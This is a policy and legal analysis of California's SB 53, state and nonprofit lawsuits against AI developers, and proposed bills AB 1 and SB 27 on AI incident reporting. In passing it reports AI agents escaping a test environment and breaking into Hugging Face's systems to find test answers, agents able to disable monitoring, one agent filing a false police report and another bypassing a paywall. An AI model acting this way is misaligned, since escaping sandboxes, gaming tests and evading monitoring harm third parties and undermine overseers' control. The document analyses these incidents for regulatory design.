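Neither claim needs a casualty threshold, because both concern the company's conduct and its effects on the public in general terms. The state can therefore include one break-in, dozens of smaller escapes and years of reassuring statements in the same case. Under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, it would have to connect them to a single, much larger incident.

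Developers lose certainty in return. Before testing a model's hacking skills, a company might ask its lawyers how well it must isolate the test. SB 53 at least refers them to the company's own framework. The UCL doesn't specify how many staff must monitor the test or what type of isolation it requires. The lawyers could reasonably advise the company to avoid public promises it may not keep, but that doesn't settle how to run the test.

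OpenAI's public response focuses on fairness. In a statement Smalley quotes, the company argued that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have found in their own models. It cited its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned and its notices to affected organisations, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. The complaint about being singled out has some force, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also entered other companies' systems, and the vagueness doctrine is meant partly to prevent arbitrary enforcement. But prosecutors rarely have to sue everyone at once, and some of the state's allegations may distinguish OpenAI from the other labs, such as that it missed warnings and refused to provide detailed information.

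### Florida, eight other states and the nonprofits

California was not the first to use general laws against an AI developer in 2026. The table compares its suit with two others.

| | Florida, 1 June | Four nonprofits, 12 November | California, 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the chief executive | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group |
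| Legal basis | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance | UCL | UCL and public nuisance |
| Main harm alleged | ChatGPT's effects on users, including children | Loss of control over models, and future catastrophe | Break-ins by AI agents, and misleading claims about safety |
| Main requests | Penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits and an injunction | An injunction | Penalties, restitution, surrender of profits and an injunction |

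Florida's complaint has ten counts over more than 80 pages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI got minors addicted to a product that imitates compassion so the company could collect their data, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. OpenAI has more room to contest the negligence and strict liability claims, since Florida would ordinarily have to link the company's conduct to actual injuries.

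On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults, for instance through dangerous medical advice. Private plaintiffs brought another five complaints around the same time. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states filed separately but coordinated, shared the same counsel and used long identical passages. One unfavourable ruling might therefore influence several of these cases, although each state has its own consumer law and courts.

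The nonprofits have made the most ambitious demand. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups, which include Public Citizen, list incidents well below any catastrophic threshold. They allege that one AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and that another got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They also cite company leaders' predictions of disaster, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

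The groups have two problems that Bonta doesn't. Private plaintiffs can sue under the UCL only if they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court has accepted staff time that an organisation diverted to deal with a harmful practice, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement, but a general fear of extinction isn't enough. A judge may also decline to order a UCL remedy that would require the court to decide complex economic policy, and stopping five companies from building new models would be an extreme example. If the groups won anyway, a law that doesn't define AI harm would restrict developers far more than SB 1047 would have.

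These complaints are good evidence of how broadly plaintiffs' lawyers read general laws, but much weaker evidence of what courts will accept. California's case is less than three weeks old, and a judge could dismiss the nuisance claim while letting the claim about misleading statements go to trial.

### Did the narrow definition move the dispute?

California's suit seems to fit the prediction that a narrow AI law pushes disputes into general law. The suits by Florida and the eight states that followed it weaken this explanation, because those states sued under general laws without having a catastrophic-risk law like SB 53. Their complaints about children and medical advice would also have fallen outside SB 1047's broader definition.

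SB 53's narrow definition may explain why Bonta did not bring a reporting claim, but a broader one might not have prevented California's suit either. If the law had required developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, and OpenAI had reported the break-in on time, the state would have had no claim about a missing report. It could still have accused OpenAI of careless testing and misleading the public, and it would still have wanted an injunction and restitution as well as penalties.

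SB 53 exempts small break-ins from reporting, but that probably doesn't protect OpenAI from claims under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another statute blocks a UCL claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. A law doesn't permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 doesn't authorise small break-ins, and it leaves duties under other laws intact.

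Illinois and New York could provide a better comparison after their AI laws take effect in January 2027. Both states have consumer protection laws and define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California. If their attorneys general also sue over incidents below the threshold while states without such AI laws mostly don't, a narrow law might be drawing attention to AI incidents that it doesn't cover. If all states sue at similar rates, the definition probably has little effect on whether they sue.

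### SB 53 in court

The two most prominent disputes involving SB 53 so far have done little to clarify its wording. Bonta relied on other laws for the break-in, and his office would neither confirm nor deny investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Courts will interpret "foreseeable and material" and the deception category of critical safety incidents only when a case depends on their meaning.

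Bonta had good reasons to avoid these questions. A case over a missing report could have failed on any of the deception category's three elements, and winning might have brought only $1 million. The UCL case could be worth much more and doesn't require a ruling on catastrophic risk. Other prosecutors will probably make the same choice, which would leave SB 53's hardest terms without a court's interpretation for years.

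New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their acts, but a company could challenge one before it takes effect, as xAI did with another California law.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. xAI sued in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the company argued that the law violated constitutional protections for trade secrets and compelled speech in breach of the First Amendment. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of training data as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The National Law Review reports that xAI wants a permanent injunction to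 stop the law from being enforced against it.

Neither of these arguments depends on vague wording. Clearer wording could make the trade-secret problem worse. AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets, which a company could attack as vague because it might mean one paragraph or ten pages. But that vagueness also lets the company publish only one paragraph. If California instead required companies to list every source and its size, xAI would know exactly what to disclose and would have more reason to object.

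The case has reached an appeals court, where the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, has joined a brief defending the law. A trial judge has probably already made a ruling, perhaps on whether to suspend the law while the case continues. Even a final decision would settle little about definitions of harm if it concerned only datasets and trade secrets.

The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which allows developers to redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. The speech argument is more likely to carry over. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law that required AI developers to publish their views on "harm to society" might face a similar challenge, because it would force companies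 to take a public position on a political question. Whether a model can help somebody build a nerve agent is a more factual matter. A narrow definition may therefore be easier to defend under the First Amendment, for reasons largely separate from fair notice.

xAI's other case may be more relevant. The company sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI Act, alleging constitutional violations, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes. As first passed, that act required developers to use reasonable care against foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". This is a broad harm with no minimum number of victims, so a ruling on whether the phrase was clear enough would be closer to the dispute over AI harm than a ruling on datasets. Colorado's act concerns decisions about things like jobs and loans, however, where courts have decades of discrimination cases to help them. They have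 no such history for catastrophic risk.

### A gap or a backstop

A critic of SB 53 could argue that its narrow definition left a gap, which the state filled with laws whose requirements were unclear in advance. Before July, OpenAI could look up the reporting threshold, but not how many escapes would make a testing programme a public nuisance. The companies that lobbied for a narrow definition wanted predictable duties, but California's suit suggests that only their duties under SB 53 are predictable.

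A defender could answer that the law usually works this way. Food companies follow detailed hygiene rules and are still liable if they poison their customers. General laws let the state sue within four months of learning who was responsible, without waiting for legislators to agree on an amendment. Bonta may also be able to use a binding agreement with OpenAI. He helped approve the company's restructuring in 2025, and the agreement he signed required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such an agreement doesn't have to define harm, but it covers only one company.

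The defender has the better argument about punishment. If the allegations are true, OpenAI seems unlikely to escape all liability just because SB 53 has a high threshold. But courts could still reject the claims, and a small penalty would make lawsuits under general laws look like a much weaker backstop.

General law is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. If the law had required companies to report unauthorised access within SB 53's 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have owed the state a report by about 5 August, counting from the day it publicly identified its models as the source. Instead, the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena near the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted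 copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively.

Broad liability could discourage companies from sharing information. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports, including one in October about agents that could disable monitoring, and the nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to publish less. That is also risky, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency too, but only if the state finds out that the company withheld something. Hugging Face helped the state in this case by noticing the attack and announcing it.

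## Proposals to fit the definition to the duty

California learned of the Hugging Face break-in because the victim announced it. The next victim may not notice an attack, or may choose not to disclose it. Since July, legal researchers, legislators and OpenAI itself have proposed changes that would make the state less reliant on victims to detect and disclose attacks. Most of these changes would stop basing developers' reporting duties on a test close to the definition of a catastrophe.

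The argument for separate definitions is mainly about cost. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 billion in damage. A $5,000 notice that was certain to prevent it would be worth requiring if the chance of catastrophe was above 1 in 200,000. A delay to a model's release that was equally certain to work but cost $100 million would be worth requiring only if the chance was above 1 in 10. A notice rarely prevents anything by itself, but even if it had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, the break-even chance would be 1 in 200, still far lower than for the delay. A single definition for both duties will therefore be too narrow for the notice or too broad for the delay.

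### A broad trigger for cheap reports

Arnold and Llerena argue most directly for fitting the definition to the duty. They say existing reporting duties are light enough to cover a wider range of events, and that legislators can keep the narrow categories for more onerous disclosures. They would choose reportable events by how much the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates are unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber abilities, and failures of safety or security.

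These criteria are more useful for choosing a reporting trigger than as the trigger itself. If the law required developers to report anything "unexpected", a developer could avoid reporting an event by claiming to have expected it. Legislators would still have to translate the criteria into events that a company's staff could recognise.

The American Enterprise Institute also favours disclosure, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This reasoning supports cheap reporting requirements more than costly restrictions, but it doesn't establish how many events the reports should cover.

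A short notice is useful only if officials can follow it up. After the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, and whether OpenAI had seen earlier warnings. The brief report that SB 53 requires would cover little of this. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple initial notice, then a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the event or when officials ask for one. They also want authorities to have the power to investigate, because nobody can list every relevant question in advance.

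LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. This could defeat a two-stage system. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and the state asks for them on day 40, the state will have only the date and short description that the broad trigger produced. The law could require companies to preserve records once they file the notice, at little extra cost.

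### Events that count without harm

Another design lists events that developers must report even if nobody is hurt, much as aviation law does, so that governments can learn of a danger before it causes harm. *AISN #63*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, says SB 53's incident reports are meant to let governments intervene before incidents "escalate into catastrophic outcomes". That is hard when most of the law's categories require a death or an injury first.

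Arnold and Llerena would include at least model theft and loss of control among reportable incidents. They would not rely only on terms like "loss of control" and "deception", because these are hard to prove. They think either should be enough to require a report, but neither should be necessary.

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, according to The Next Web, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. These incidents would involve conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

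This wording is broad because it has no casualty or dollar threshold, and "could" seems to include attacks that fail. It would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in, since the models got past another company's security to look for test answers. But it would not cover an agent that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, because no third party was involved. It might also not cover an agent that deleted a hospital's backups without reading them, because destroying information may not count as compromising its confidentiality.

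The proposed duty to monitor may matter as much as the definition, because a reporting deadline that starts only when a company discovers a harm gives it no reason to search its logs.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, though it later backed the stronger New York and Illinois laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed its admission that a model can be dangerous before release. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider gave the more cynical explanation that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. Both explanations can be true, but the request would still have created new duties for OpenAI. It is therefore better evidence that companies can tolerate a broader trigger than a trade group's complaint is evidence that they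 can't.

### A core that an agency can update

Because a list of reportable events will go out of date, Arnold and Llerena want the legislature to give an agency "narrowly scoped" power to refine the reporting rules. The agency could add events as new dangers appeared and remove events that had become routine and well understood. New York has given an agency rule-making power, but California has not.

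Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the law's annual review doesn't cover its definition of an incident, so changing that definition still requires a new statute.

An earlier version of SB 53 shows how legislators could limit such a power. The explainer *SB 53 FAQs* describes a provision that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of "large developer" so that it kept covering well-resourced companies at the frontier. The Attorney General could not have extended the definition to "less well-resourced developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier" without new legislation. Legislators removed the provision before SB 53 passed.

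The same approach could apply to incidents. For example, the legislature could define catastrophic risk in the statute and let Cal OES add only reportable events in which a frontier model got around a security control. Cal OES could then respond to a new kind of escape within months, but it could not require reports about biased hiring or use its rules to stop a release.

The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues gives a reason for this flexibility, an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, and governments that wait leave people exposed. A rule that an agency can revise is less of a commitment than a statute, so it makes early action less risky. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also counts the method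 of triage, or sorting reports by urgency, among the early choices that will shape the law for years.

Several people involved in the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations it concerns. One writer now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. They give the report useful expertise, but its views on implementation are no longer entirely those of outsiders.

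### Reports on a schedule

A duty to report regularly applies whether or not an incident has met a threshold. SB 53's summaries of internal-use assessments already work this way, but Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a developer can't reduce what it must report by assessing less.

METR argues that periodic reports save time and reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. Periodic reports also suit models that a company uses internally for months but never releases.

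A fixed form would also give the state an answer it could check. If a company had to report how many times its model had entered an outside system without permission, and it wrote "none", the state could use the logs to check whether that was true. If the company instead filed no incident report, the state would not know whether it had failed to look, had found nothing, or had decided that what it found didn't count. The form would still need a definition of unauthorised access, but the company could not use a severity threshold to justify leaving the answer out.

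Scheduled reports are too slow for emergencies. An attack in the second week of July might not appear in a quarterly report until October. Scheduled reports would work best alongside short incident notices, so that officials learn of each attack quickly and can later see how often attacks occur.

### The two California bills

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that the critics who had called the risks science fiction were wrong. He and several others, including Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, now consider abandoning SB 1047 a mistake. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

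Their case depends more on the duties SB 1047 would have imposed than on its definition of harm. Calvin argued that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and an obligation to prevent losses of control. Even with a perfect reporting trigger, the state would have learned of the break-in only after it happened, whereas an auditor might have noticed beforehand that the test environment was badly secured.

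AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would change both the definition and the duties. In her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), she says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold. Mowshowitz writes in *RTFB* (2026), a commentary on the bill, that AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems automating AI research and so helping to build more capable successors. The table compares the bill's main terms with current law.

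| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Four categories, three of which require harm | Expanded to include "recent loss-of-control incidents from this past summer" |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Catastrophic risk | Three pathways, without self-improvement | Also covers recursive self-improvement |
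| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |

AB 1 mostly follows the design in which events count even if they cause no harm. The summary makes the bill's aim clear, but "loss of control" will need a careful definition to keep the bill from covering trivial escapes. The summary doesn't mention theft of model weights, which Arnold and Llerena would make reportable even if no one is injured.

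AB 1 departs from their advice on deadlines. They would allow longer deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, so that staff could concentrate on containing the damage. AB 1 would widen the definition and shorten the deadline from 15 days to one. A one-day deadline may be manageable if the first report needs only a few sentences, but a full technical account written that quickly would be mostly guesswork.

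The bill would also let Cal OES issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. This again raises the problem of using one definition for several duties. An order to shut down a model could cost a company millions, far more than reporting a minor escape. Unless orders require a stricter test than reports, every event that legislators add to the definition to get information will also expand the state's emergency powers. Companies would then have good reason to resist a definition they might otherwise accept.

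AB 1's other duties would apply whether or not an incident occurs. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally or releasing it, and the state would assign evaluators to work inside the large developers, where they could see events that a company had decided not to report.

The other bill, SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, relies on scheduled reports. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes monthly reports on a developer's models and use of computing power, which independent evaluators would verify. The reports would show how much computing power goes to reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

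These reports would avoid the need to estimate casualties, but they would create another problem of definition, because someone would have to decide what each computing hour was for. A project that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and more profitable. Cal OES could require developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power on reducing risk, and a company close to that minimum would be tempted to classify the whole project as safety work.

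SB 27 would also give Cal OES much more power than the rule-making Arnold and Llerena have in mind. The agency could limit the computing power developers use to build more capable systems, and delay or restrict internal use of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz supports both bills but calls SB 27 "a lot more aggressive", and would not have endorsed a bill like it a year ago for fear it would be implemented poorly.

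Attorney General Rob Bonta is co-sponsoring both bills, and at least one OpenAI employee, Jason Wolfe, supports them. The new legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, under a new governor, Xavier Becerra. Neither bill has had a vote, and SB 53's definition changed substantially in its last two months.

### Objections to widening

A broader law might bring in more reports than the state can read. A two-stage system is the best solution. If developers had 300 reportable events a year and each full report took 100 hours, reporting would take 30,000 hours. If each event instead needed a two-hour notice, and officials asked for full reports on the 20 most worrying, the total would be 2,600 hours. Developers could also combine minor events into anonymised totals, which Arnold and Llerena recommend partly so that a company isn't punished for looking hard for problems.

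Delegated power is harder to defend because an agency that can add to a definition can turn a narrow law into a broad one without a vote, and companies would struggle to plan for duties that might change every year. Legislators can respond by limiting the agency in the statute, as the abandoned provision on large developers did. Data Governance Signal reports that SB 27 would instead require Cal OES to make findings and review less burdensome options before acting. Such requirements slow an agency down and give a court something to review, but they don't limit the subjects the agency can regulate as clearly as a list would.

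Another objection is that the burden would favour the largest companies. If monitoring and reporting cost $2 million a year, they would take 2 percent of a $100 million research budget but only 0.02 percent of a $10 billion one. Mowshowitz answers that the bills' meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier developers and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This answer is convincing for SB 27's limits on computing power, which would directly constrain the companies with the most of it, but less so for AB 1's reporting duties, because the lower computing threshold would bring in more developers. But AB 1 reserves its strongest requirements for developers that spend over $100 million a year, and for the rest a short notice would be much cheaper than an embedded evaluator.

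Some critics want Congress to act instead. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from acting alone. OpenAI proposes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard. Calvin replied that this seemed much like normal federalism to him.

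OpenAI had proposed in 2025 that California treat a company as meeting the state's requirements if it joined the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* objected that companies could then ignore California's law by following looser guidelines.

*AISN #63* explains that SB 53 lets Cal OES defer to federal incident-reporting requirements that are equivalent to the state's or stricter. Congress has not passed any, so a broader state law would not duplicate one for now. But if California widens its definition and Congress later adopts the current one, the federal rule would not be equivalent, and developers might have to file two sets of reports.
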